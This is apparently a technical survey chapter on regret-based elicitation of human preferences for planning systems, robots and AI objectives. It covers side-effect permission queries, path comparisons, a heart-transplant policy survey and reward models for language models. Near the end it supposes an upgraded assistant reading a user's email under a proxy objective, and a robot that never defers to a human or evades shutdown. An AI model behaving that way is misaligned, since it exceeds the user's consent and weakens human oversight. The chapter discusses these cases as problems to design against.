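Like the rental car experiments, these tests used correct answers. They also assumed that somebody could judge each reward separately, which is a strong assumption when a person is answering.

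### Immediate reward and long-term value

A reward covers only what happens at one step, but people tend to think about where a step leads. Regan and Boutilier note that people may confuse the reward of an action with its long-term value. Suppose the noise in the doorway is worth −15 to the owner, but she badly wants the hall cleaned. The robot asks whether going to the hall is worth at least −10. The correct answer is no, but if she thinks of the clean hall and says yes, the system counts the benefit of a clean hall twice, once in this reward and again in the reward for cleaning there.

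They propose asking people to compare *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) or whole policies instead. The answers are easy to use. If $n$ and $n'$ count the discounted visits along two trajectories, a preference for the one with counts $n$ means

$$n \cdot r \ge n' \cdot r$$

which is another linear constraint on the rewards. A comparison of policies gives the same constraint with visit frequencies in place of the counts.

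Short trajectories do not remove the confusion, however. Suppose the robot asks the owner to choose between cleaning the kitchen for two steps and going to the hall and cleaning there once. Under every candidate reward function, the kitchen sequence is worth at least 7.6 and the hall sequence at most 5.2, so a correct answer would add no information. But the owner might choose the hall sequence because it leaves the robot where she wants it, and her answer would then contradict every candidate. The correct answer is in doubt only if the sequences last at least three steps.

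Asking someone to compare policies avoids this problem because the question is directly about long-term value. In the example, either answer to "kitchen or hall?" reduces regret to zero. The owner can picture a robot that stays in one room, but a policy for hundreds of states, with random events in each, is hard to present.

In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini avoid numerical questions. Their algorithm starts with the order of the rewards but not their values, and a tutor compares sequences of rewards while the algorithm plans. The questions come from comparisons needed for planning, so the system does not have to learn the rewards first.

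When a question is asked may matter as much as how it is worded. In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, Perrault and Boutilier say that people often answer more easily and accurately about conditions they are experiencing or have just experienced. Someone in a room at 19 degrees can say whether it is too cold, but in July she may find it harder to say how she would feel about that temperature in January. In their model, the effort and the error rate of an answer depend on the current state. The system may then have a reason to bring about a state so that it can ask about it, so it has to plan its questions and actions together. For the cleaning robot, asking about the hall while inside it could mean a loss of up to 18 to the owner from noise.

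### Reward functions with fewer unknowns

In their next papers, Regan and Boutilier tried to make the regret calculation fast enough to run between questions. Their main tool is the set of *nondominated* policies, those that are optimal under at least one candidate reward function. In the cleaning example, the kitchen and hall policies are nondominated, while moving back and forth is dominated. The rival in the witness is always nondominated, so a system with a complete list of nondominated policies can find the rival by solving one small linear program for each. On very small random problems, this took roughly a tenth as long as their 2009 method.

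The list can be extremely long, however. The table shows averages over 20 problems with 64 states each, using computers of 2010.

| Unknown reward terms | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The problem is hard because of the number of separate unknowns in the reward function. The number of states had much less effect. When the reward depended on only two features, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies from about 3 to 11.

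This is a good reason to use *additive* rewards, in which each feature of the state contributes its own term. A robot's reward might be one number for how clean the room is plus another for how much noise it makes. The same few numbers then apply in every state. If $F_i(v)$ is the discounted number of steps on which feature $i$ has the value $v$, the value of a policy is

$$\sum_i \sum_v F_i(v)\, r_i(v)$$

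A single answer about noise therefore affects every state in which the robot is noisy. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) developed rules for choosing questions about such rewards, along with exact and approximate methods for finding the recommendation. They tested these rules and methods on autonomic computing and assistive technology.

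When even an additive reward has too many nondominated policies, a system can work with a partial list of them. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, update this list during questioning. Each answer makes some policies dominated, so the system removes them and uses the space for new ones. Their algorithm adds the policy that corrects the largest error in the current list and tracks how large the remaining error could be. That error fell to well under 1% of its starting value with 500 policies, and to nearly 0.1% with 2,000.

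The error limit makes the approximation safe to use for stopping. If the best policy under every candidate reward function is at most $\varepsilon$ better than the best one on the list, the regret calculated from the list is too low by at most $\varepsilon$. A system with a tolerance of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 should therefore keep asking until the calculated regret is 9 or less.

### Asking permission for side effects

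The work described so far assumes that the system knows which rewards to ask about and that a small loss is acceptable. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers an agent that knows its task but not which side effects the person would mind. For example, a robot going to turn off a switch might dirty a carpet, move a box of fragile objects or leave open a door through which the cat could escape.

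The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups. It may change *free* features, must not change *locked* ones, and doesn't yet know whether it may change the rest. It treats each unknown feature as locked until the person gives permission to change it. The agent may ask one question, requesting permission to change at most $k$ features.

Minimax regret is used here to compare questions instead of policies. Let $u(Q, C)$ be the value of the best safe policy after the agent has asked about the features in $Q$, if the person permits changes to the features in $C$. The pairwise regret of asking $Q$ instead of $Q'$ is

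$$\max_C \; [\,u(Q', C) - u(Q, C)\,]$$

Suppose a robot knows a safe route of 20 steps. It could shorten the route to 8 steps by crossing the carpet, to 14 by opening the door, or to 10 by opening the door and moving the box. The robot may ask about two of the three features.

| Features in the question | What the person permits in the worst case | Best route after this question | Best route after another question | Maximum regret |
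|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Door and box | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Carpet and box | Door and box | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Door and box | Carpet | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. The limit of 4 is on how far the robot falls short of what it could achieve with the best question of the same size, not of a robot that knows all the person's wishes, although the two shortfalls happen to be the same in this example.

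To avoid examining every combination, the algorithm first finds the features that some optimal safe policy would change. For example, it has no reason to ask about a box in a corner that no good route passes. In the paper's example with four relevant features, the algorithm needed to solve only 5 of the 16 possible planning problems in this step. A second procedure searches for the best question and skips those it can prove are no better than one already examined.

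Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method in 1,500 simulations on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a question with the lowest maximum regret, and was much faster than exhaustive search for longer questions. The chain-of-adversaries method, which at each step adds all the unknown features that the adversary's chosen policy would change, was almost as good for very short questions. Its disadvantage was largest when questions covered four features and ten were relevant. Careful selection matters less when there are few unknowns to choose from or when questions cover nearly all of them.

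The chain method also too readily chooses questions that are useful together only if the person gives the right answers. In a variation where opening a door might be acceptable if the robot closes it afterwards, the chain method asked whether the door could be left open and whether it could be opened and closed again. The minimax method asked about opening the door and about the carpet. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so knowing about the carpet was more valuable.

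An approximate calculation is less dangerous here than in reward elicitation. If the agent chooses a poor question, it may take a longer route, but it still changes only what the person has permitted. This protection depends on correct answers and a complete list of features. If the list omits the cat, the robot cannot ask about it, and opening a free door may still let the cat out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that are unaware of their side effects, and proposes learning about these effects from the person's feedback or changing the environment to make these effects less harmful.

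The 2018 method also needs a safe policy to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot doesn't have one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, and it uses a probability for each permission to keep the expected number of questions low.

For example, suppose one route needs permissions 1 and 2, and another needs permissions 1 and 3. Permission 1 has a 50% chance of being granted, and the others have a 60% chance each. Pursuing the most likely route and starting with its most likely permission takes an average of 2.24 questions. Starting with permission 1 takes an average of 1.7, because a refusal immediately rules out both routes.

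### Comparing a robot's paths

Robots can show people what they propose to do, which makes comparison queries practical. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) show a person two paths for the same task and ask which is better. The cost of a path is a sum of features such as speed, distance from other cars and time spent in certain areas, each multiplied by an unknown weight.

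Many earlier methods chose the two paths to learn as much as possible about the weights. Wilde and colleagues object that different weights often lead to the same path. When they drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car, the weights varied smoothly, but the resulting path errors fell into a few distinct groups. Distinguishing weights within a group would not change how the car drives.

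Their method therefore looks for two paths that would be costly to confuse. Let $P_w$ be the best path under weights $w$, and let $c(P, w)$ be the cost of path $P$ under those weights. Regret is a ratio:

$$\rho(w, w') = \frac{c(P_w, w')}{c(P_{w'}, w')}$$

A ratio of 1.5 means that a person with weights $w'$ would find the path 50% more costly than her best one. The system picks the two sets of weights that maximise

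$$p(w)\, p(w')\, [\,\rho(w, w') + \rho(w', w)\,]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the weights given the answers so far. It then shows the person the best path for each. The probabilities keep it from asking about weights that her answers have made unlikely, and no single wrong answer eliminates any weights.

This differs from the current-solution comparison, which always includes the recommendation. With options A, B, C and D from the earlier example, the current-solution question is "A or D?", which can leave a regret of 30. Applying the two-way rule to utility differences, with all candidates equally likely, gives "B or D?" instead, which leaves 15. The rule isn't guaranteed to always find the better question. After a fixed number of questions, the system returns the best path for the average weights rather than minimising maximum regret, so there is no limit on the loss.

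Wilde and colleagues compared their regret method with one that chooses questions by *entropy*, a measure of the information an answer gives about the weights. They ran each experiment 200 times with ten questions. The simulated people made more mistakes when two paths were similar, but the regret method assumed a fixed accuracy of 85%, so its error model didn't perfectly match their behavior.

| Task | Path error, regret questions | Path error, entropy questions | Correct answers, regret | Correct answers, entropy |
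|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | About equal overall, lower in the middle | About equal overall, slightly lower at the end | 94% | 84% |
| Driving, more features | Mean and median near 0 after 8 questions | Median about 0.05 after 10 questions | 96% | 92% |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Nearly all runs at 0 after 5 questions | Mean still about 0.15 after 8 questions | 99% | 99% |

A path error of 0.05 means a loss of 5% relative to the best path. On the simple driving task, entropy questions gave more accurate estimates of the weights, but the car drove no better. Regret questions were also easier to answer, because two paths usually look quite different to the person when confusing them would cause a large loss. This is an advantage over comparisons between near-ties, but here it follows from the formula used to simulate mistakes, not from observing people's choices.

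They then checked whether a good result in one situation predicted good results in others. In the simple driving task, path error in the training scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error when the other car started elsewhere. The correlation for errors in the weights was only 0.28. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted results in other situations. Most of its weights belonged to particular areas of the building, so a route through one part gave no information about the rest. A robot that has reached low regret on one route may therefore have to start asking questions again for another. The 2026 heart-transplantation paper likewise warns that a limit on regret generally does not carry over to new options.

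*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) extends the rule to *scale feedback*, in which people also indicate how strongly they prefer one path. The regret rule needs less computation than the information-based alternative because it does not have to consider every answer the person might give. This matters more when the answer can be any point on a scale instead of one of two paths. Wilde and colleagues had left testing with real users for future work, so their results do not show whether people find these questions as easy as the simulations suggest.

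## What the method implies for asking people about an AI system's objectives

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs some account of what they want, and nobody can write out a complete one. Stuart Russell has proposed that such systems should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. That leaves open what a system should ask and when it knows enough to act. Regret-based elicitation suggests an answer:

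1. People have little time and attention for questions.
2. Many details of an objective never change which policy is best.
3. The system should therefore ask only where an answer could change its choice of policy.
4. It can act once the loss it might still cause is small enough to tolerate.

### How well the argument holds up

Attention is scarce when one person has to answer every question. In the survey on heart transplant policy in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), people who gave up had answered about eight questions on average. Demonstrations take time too. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary recordings of human behaviour may include few of the risky situations in which a system most needs to be reliable, so someone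 has to demonstrate them on purpose. But an objective that will govern a million decisions can justify thousands of questions if many people share the work. Attention is then less of a constraint, and disagreement among the people becomes the harder problem.

Simulations support the claim that some details of an objective are irrelevant. In a 2009 experiment, for example, Regan and Boutilier's system asked about only 12% of the rewards. But it is too strong to say that these details never matter, because a detail is irrelevant only to a particular set of policies and can start to matter when the set changes.

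A system that asks only questions whose answers could change the choice can miss errors in its model of the person, because it uses that model to select the questions. Such an error may show up only when the system asks a question whose answer the model already predicts with confidence.

The method calls for acting once the possible loss is tolerable. The limit on that loss holds if the true objective is among the candidates, the answers are right and the available policies stay the same. As earlier examples showed, a wrong answer or a missing candidate can make the limit false. The available policies change whenever the system gains a new ability, so the limit may then no longer hold.

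### New options reopen old questions

In the earlier example with options A, B and C, suppose the person has correctly confirmed that B is worth at least 55. The system recommends B with a minimax regret of 5 and stops. Then a new option E, worth between 40 and 90, becomes available.

| Option | Maximum regret before E | Maximum regret with E |
|---|---|---|
| A [50, 60] | 30 | 40 |
| B [55, 80] | 5 | 35 |
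| C [0, 48] | 80 | 90 |
| E [40, 90] | not available | 40 |

B is still the recommendation, but E has raised minimax regret from 5 to 35, as D did in the original example. One more question, asking whether she prefers B or E, brings regret back to 5 whichever she chooses.

The guarantee still holds for the old options, so B falls short of A by at most 5. The opportunity she might be missing has grown, but a system that stays with B does her no new harm. The danger is in switching to E without asking, because E could be 40 points worse than B.

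A new option doesn't always raise regret. If E were worth between 78 and 82, the system would recommend it with a regret of 2. But regret-driven questioning makes an increase more likely, because the details it skips may be the ones that distinguish the new options.

Suppose an assistant plans trips using only public information, and its best plan is worth 6 points to the user. She would dislike having the assistant read her email, which would take away an unknown $w$ points, between 0 and 10. None of the available plans involves reading email, so the assistant has no reason to ask about $w$, and its regret is zero. An upgrade then lets it read her email and produce a plan worth $9 - w$. Keeping the old plan could now leave her up to 3 points worse off than switching, while switching could leave her up to 7 points worse off than keeping it. The assistant should keep the old plan and ask whether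 $w$ is at least 3, because the answer determines which plan is better for her.

The same example shows what goes wrong with a *proxy objective*, a single function that stands in for what people really want. If the designers had scored only the quality of the plans, the omission would have made no difference before the upgrade, and no test of the assistant's choices would have revealed it. After the upgrade, the assistant would score the new plan at 9 and read the email. In general, let $\hat{u}$ be the proxy, $\hat{x}$ the option it ranks highest and $x^*$ the option that is really best. Since $\hat{x}$ scores at least as high as $x^*$ under the proxy,

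$$u(x^*) - u(\hat{x}) \le [\,u(x^*) - \hat{u}(x^*)\,] + [\,\hat{u}(\hat{x}) - u(\hat{x})\,]$$

The second bracket is how much the proxy overrates the chosen option. Picking the option with the highest proxy score favours overrated options, and a more capable system has more options to pick from.

A system that computes regret has an advantage here only if its model includes $w$. It then keeps the whole range of $w$ from 0 to 10 and can detect that the range has begun to matter. If the model has no term for privacy, the system will report zero regret even while it reads the email. A designer can recompute regret whenever the system gains an ability, and disable the new options until regret is back within the tolerance.

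### Learning the weights of heart transplant policy

The alternative is to learn the objective well enough to use with any later set of options. Zilberstein and colleagues did this because they wanted to optimise the rules for allocating donor hearts in the United States, which are under review. Earlier surveys about organ allocation often asked which of two patients should come first. The researchers argue that such questions confuse means with ends, so they asked about the results of a whole allocation system instead. One comparison set more life years and fewer deaths on the waiting list against fewer transplants for people from poor communities. People could choose either side or "too close to call".

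They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of six outcomes, and their method finds the weights in two phases:

1. For up to 30 questions, the system works much like the polyhedral method. It makes up two outcome profiles that are equally good under the weights at the analytic centre and asks which is better.
2. If the weights are still too uncertain, the system covers the range of possible weights with a fine grid of profiles. The person sorts a small random sample of these by pairwise comparisons. The system then deletes every profile that the resulting order proves to be no better than the top one, and repeats the process with those left.

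The proof in the second phase needs no further answers. If she prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ and $x_2$ to $x_3$, and if

$$x_1 - x = \alpha_1 (x_1 - x_2) + \alpha_2 (x_2 - x_3) \quad \text{with } \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \ge 0$$

then $x$ cannot be better than $x_1$ under any weights that fit her answers. Sorting a sample of the right size removes about half of the grid or more on average, which limits the expected number of questions in advance. The first phase alone has no such limit, and neither does minimax regret as Boutilier and others have used it.

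In simulations with six outcomes, the two-phase method needed fewer questions than minimax regret. But the simulations computed regret over all conceivable profiles rather than a fixed menu, so that low regret would guarantee accurate weights. This removed the advantage minimax regret gets from ignoring details that don't matter.

Twenty-six members of academic communities completed the real survey, answering 39.8 questions on average (ranging from 17 to 74). Each then answered ten random comparisons as a check, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers. Many of the misses were near-ties, since the figure rises to 91.2% if errors of up to 0.1 in utility don't count. The researchers also gave three language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants, to see whether a more flexible predictor would do better. The best of these predicted 79.2% of 130 answers,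 four fewer than the weighted sum, which predicted 82.3%.

The researchers averaged the weights and trained a policy to maximise the result. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it in a simulator on the rest of that year. The last row of the table compares each policy's utility with that of an ideal policy that knows all future donors and patients.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current US policy | Most life years first | Trained policy |
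|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
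| Utility relative to perfect foresight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Most of the increase from 0.66 to 0.95 didn't depend on the survey, because a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years reaches 0.92. The score also uses the same averaged weights that the policy was trained on, so it cannot show whether those weights are right. The evidence for that is the validation answers, which come from a small group that was not a sample of patients or transplant doctors.

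The trained policy is better than the current one on every outcome except distance, so a regret-based system choosing between just these two would only need to ask how much distance matters. The researchers ask 40 questions because the set of feasible policies will keep changing with the patients, the supply of donors and medical practice. They also want to combine different people's weights, which a separate recommendation for each person would not allow.

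A short calculation shows what accurate weights provide. Let $u$ be the real weights and $\hat{u}$ the learned ones, both scaled to length 1 and at most $\varepsilon$ apart. If the system picks $\hat{x}$ when $x^*$ is really best, then

$$u \cdot x^* - u \cdot \hat{x} \le (u - \hat{u}) \cdot (x^* - \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert x^* - \hat{x} \rVert$$

This is true for any menu, including one that nobody had thought of during the survey. The study used $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so confusing two profiles that are 0.2 apart causes a loss of at most 0.01. But the limit grows with the distance between the profiles. A more capable system may reach more extreme outcomes, where the same small error in the weights can cause a larger loss. The calculation also covers only new ways of achieving the same six outcomes, so it does not apply if a new policy affects a seventh.

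Learning the weights makes sense when there are few of them, many decisions depend on them and the options keep changing. The number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so a method that takes 40 questions for six outcomes would take far more for the 150 parameters of the car-rental problem. Stopping at low regret suits an objective with many weights and a decision made once from a fixed set of options. A general-purpose assistant fits neither description well, because its objective has many weights and its options keep changing. A reasonable compromise would be to compute regret over its current options plus those it is likely to gain soon. The trip-planning assistant would then ask about email before its upgrade.

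### Learning a reward or learning a good policy

Bajgar and colleagues study the same choice of aims for agents that learn from demonstrations. The system picks a starting situation, a person shows what she would do from there, and the system updates a probability distribution over reward functions. It assumes that she makes mistakes, choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

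To learn the reward, the system requests the demonstration that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. To find a good policy, it tries to meet a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) criterion, the earlier rule of stopping once the probability of a loss above $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$.

For this second aim, the system compares its current choice in every state with each alternative and sorts the possible loss into three classes: zero, below $(1 - \gamma)\varepsilon$, or larger, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A loss below $(1 - \gamma)\varepsilon$ at each step adds up to less than $\varepsilon$ over the whole run. The system then requests the demonstration expected to be most informative about these classes. It stops asking about a state once the best action there is clear, even if the rewards are still uncertain.

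Aiming to learn the reward and aiming to learn a good policy led to different results in one experiment but not in another. In a ten-by-ten grid with only two starting squares, the policy method that also weighted each state by how often the policy visits it had zero true regret after 50 demonstrated actions, and had met the PAC criterion with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1. The reward method and the policy method without the weighting both did worse on both measures, which suggests that focusing on relevant states made the difference. In an eight-by-eight grid where the agent could start anywhere, the methods performed about equally well on both aims. Nearly every reward in that grid matters to some starting square, so a system has little to gain by being selective.

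Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed, the first for this kind of learning from imperfect demonstrations. The bound is only of theoretical interest so far, because it exceeds a trillion for the ten-by-ten grid with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

Unlike minimax regret, the PAC criterion does not limit how large the unlikely losses can be, and it depends on the prior distribution and on $\beta$. But minimax regret could not simply replace it here, because a person who sometimes errs might take any action under any reward function. No demonstration would eliminate a candidate reward function, so regret over all the candidates would never fall.

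Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, start from a large set of recorded actions that have no rewards attached. The system may request the reward of only a few of them. It fits a reward model to those labels, uses the model to fill in the rest and then learns a policy. In a linear model, the loss from this policy is, with high probability, at most

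$$\Gamma + \frac{2\alpha}{1 - \gamma} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\sigma(s,a)^2\,]}$$

The term $\Gamma$ reflects gaps in the recordings, which labels can't fill. $\sigma$ is the reward model's uncertainty, averaged over the situations that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits, and $\alpha$ sets the width of the confidence interval. The formula doesn't include uncertainty about other situations, which is how it expresses the argument about irrelevant details.

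The system doesn't know the best policy, so the method, called SURE, uses the recorded actions that currently look most valuable as a substitute. It estimates how likely each unlabelled action is to lead towards them, multiplies this estimate by a measure of uncertainty, and requests a label for the action with the highest product. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 score, visits multiplied by gap, has the same form.

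The table gives the share of recorded states that needed labels before the policy reached 95% of the performance possible with every label.

| Rule for choosing labels | Medium maze | Large maze | Simulated running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Likely to lead to valuable states only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
| Random | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

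Even when states were chosen at random for labelling, at least 92% were left unlabelled, because the reward model generalises from one state to another. That part of the reduction is little evidence of which details matter. Choosing which states to label more selectively then reduced the number of labels by a further factor of 10 to 19. The medium maze has two million recorded steps, so 0.20% is still about 4,000 labels if nearly all the states are distinct. A simulator can supply that many, but one person could not in a sitting.

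SURE uses a fixed number of labels and has no rule for stopping once the loss reaches a given level. The formula can't directly provide such a rule because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown. A designer could get a valid upper limit by replacing the average uncertainty with the highest uncertainty in any state. But lowering that limit would require labelling states that no good policy visits, which is also why halving the largest gap is inefficient.

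### Comparisons for training language models

Developers often use human comparisons to adjust language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the common procedure. The language model writes two answers, a person says which is better, and a reward model learns to predict such choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

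Regret seems well suited to choosing which pairs to show people. Zhang and colleagues mention training on such comparisons as a motivation for SURE, but their experiments involve small artificial problems, mazes and simulated running. SURE also doesn't use a level of regret to decide when to stop. A regret-based stopping rule for a language model would raise two difficulties that don't arise in a survey with six weights.

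One difficulty is that the candidate set becomes much larger. The possible values of six weights form a small region, and each answer rules out part of it. A large neural network can fit the same comparisons in a vast number of ways that disagree about texts unlike those people have judged. If all of these count as candidates, the adversary can almost always find one that makes another policy look far better, so regret stays high however many questions people answer. The designer therefore has to assume something about how preferences carry over from one text to another, and the guarantee depends on how good that assumption is.

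The other difficulty is that each option is a whole language model, so finding the best rival under one candidate reward function means training another model. Constraint generation needed up to 63 rivals for a single calculation in the car-rental problem, and the system repeats the calculation after each answer.

A much smaller version is practical. Suppose three reward models score one answer at 8, 7 and 3, a second at 6, 6 and 6, and a third at 4, 8 and 5. The maximum regrets of the answers are 3, 2 and 4, so the system recommends the second. It could also use these figures to decide which pair to show a person, but not to justify stopping, because the three reward models are only a sample of the candidates and the loss might be much larger under a fourth.

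### Many people with conflicting preferences

Most AI systems serve more than one person. Lu and Boutilier (2020), in *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, extend minimax regret to votes in which the system knows only part of each voter's ranking. An option's maximum regret is the most by which its score under the voting rule could fall short of the winner's, over all ways of completing the rankings. The system has to decide whom to ask as well as what to ask, and it uses a version of the current-solution strategy for both.

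Suppose three people share a household robot and must choose among policies X, Y and Z. They use the Borda rule, which gives 2 points to a first place, 1 to a second and 0 to a third. One person ranks them X, Y, Z and another ranks them Y, X, Z, so X and Y have 3 points each and Z has none. The third person hasn't answered yet. She might rank Y first and X last, which would put X 2 points behind Y, so the maximum regret of X is 2. By symmetry, the maximum regret of Y is also 2. Asking her whether she prefers X or Y reduces the maximum regret to zero, because the one she prefers will win wherever she ranks Z.

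Lu and Boutilier report that, on both random and real data, their method often found the best option from a relatively small part of the voters' preferences. Calculating regret is fast for several common voting rules, including Borda, but intractable for some others.

Zero regret here means that people's answers are enough to identify the winning policy, though some people may still dislike it. If two people rank the policies X, Y, Z and the third ranks them Z, Y, X, then X wins under Borda with 4 points, although it is the third person's last choice. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would select Y. More questions cannot settle which rule is right, because all three rankings are already complete.

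Averaging people's weights, as the transplant study did, involves a similar but less obvious choice about how to scale them. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two outcomes and another cares about both equally. The second outcome gets 25% of the average weight if each person's weights are scaled to add up to 1, but 29% if they are scaled to form a vector of length 1. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging requires a common scale and that other ways of combining preferences are possible. The average also hides disagreement. In their survey, the weight on transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

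Offering several options can reduce the conflict between voters. Lu and Boutilier also consider choosing a small set of options, where each voter benefits from her favourite. A developer could do this by offering three versions of an assistant, but a country that needs a single policy for allocating donor hearts could not.

### Incomplete preferences and irreversible harms

One person's values can also conflict. Suppose someone who cares about honesty and kindness, but has no settled way of trading one for the other, asks an assistant to draft a difficult letter. A frank draft scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, a tactful one scores 2 and 8, and a mixed one scores 5 and 5. If the system treats the two standards as candidate utility functions, the mixed draft has the lowest maximum regret, 3.

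The usual next step is to ask her to choose between the frank draft and the tactful one. If she has to answer, she might say "frank" today and "tactful" tomorrow. If she says "frank", the system discards kindness as a candidate and reports zero regret for the frank draft, which is still 6 points worse than the tactful one by a standard she holds. Treating her hesitation as a near-tie would also be wrong, because a small improvement to one draft would settle a near-tie but would not end her hesitation.

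Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look partly irrational to the system. That affects how the system treats her afterwards. They analyse a game in which a robot can act immediately, do nothing or let the human decide. If the human sometimes errs and the robot is certain about what she wants, letting her decide is never its best move. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned from 30 noisy choices and kept only its single best estimate never deferred to her, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. Letting people say that neither option is better would avoid creating false certainty. The system would then have to accept some remaining regret, because asking more questions would not reveal anything further.

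Irreversible harms also raise a doubt about the tolerance itself. A tolerance of 10 allows a 0.1% chance of a harm that the person values at −10,000, since the expected loss is 10. That risk counts the same as a minor inconvenience that is certain to happen. Someone who makes many decisions can recover from small losses and correct the system after each one, but correcting the system can't undo an irreversible harm.

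Minimax regret also counts a missed benefit as heavily as a harm of the same size. Suppose an action could be worth anything from −60, if it destroys something irreplaceable, to 100, and doing nothing is worth 0. The maximum regret is 100 for doing nothing and 60 for acting, so the recommendation is to act. With a tolerance of 10, the system would first ask more questions, because a maximum regret of 60 is too high. But if the person stops answering, the system should not act on that recommendation by default.

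Benavoli and colleagues propose keeping shutdown out of such trade-offs by giving a shutdown instruction *lexical priority* over the robot's other tasks. The robot compares its options on obedience to the instruction first and uses their other merits only to break ties, so no amount of success at a task can compensate for evading shutdown. The same structure could apply to irreversible harms, with regret and a tolerance used only to choose among options that pass the test for such harms.

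Strict priority works less well when the harm is uncertain. Almost any action carries some tiny risk of permanent damage, and a robot that always minimised that risk first would ignore everything else. A designer would have to set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. This is also a tolerance, but a large benefit elsewhere cannot justify exceeding it. Where the system can identify the possible harm beforehand, it can avoid the action until the person permits it, as with the side-effect queries.
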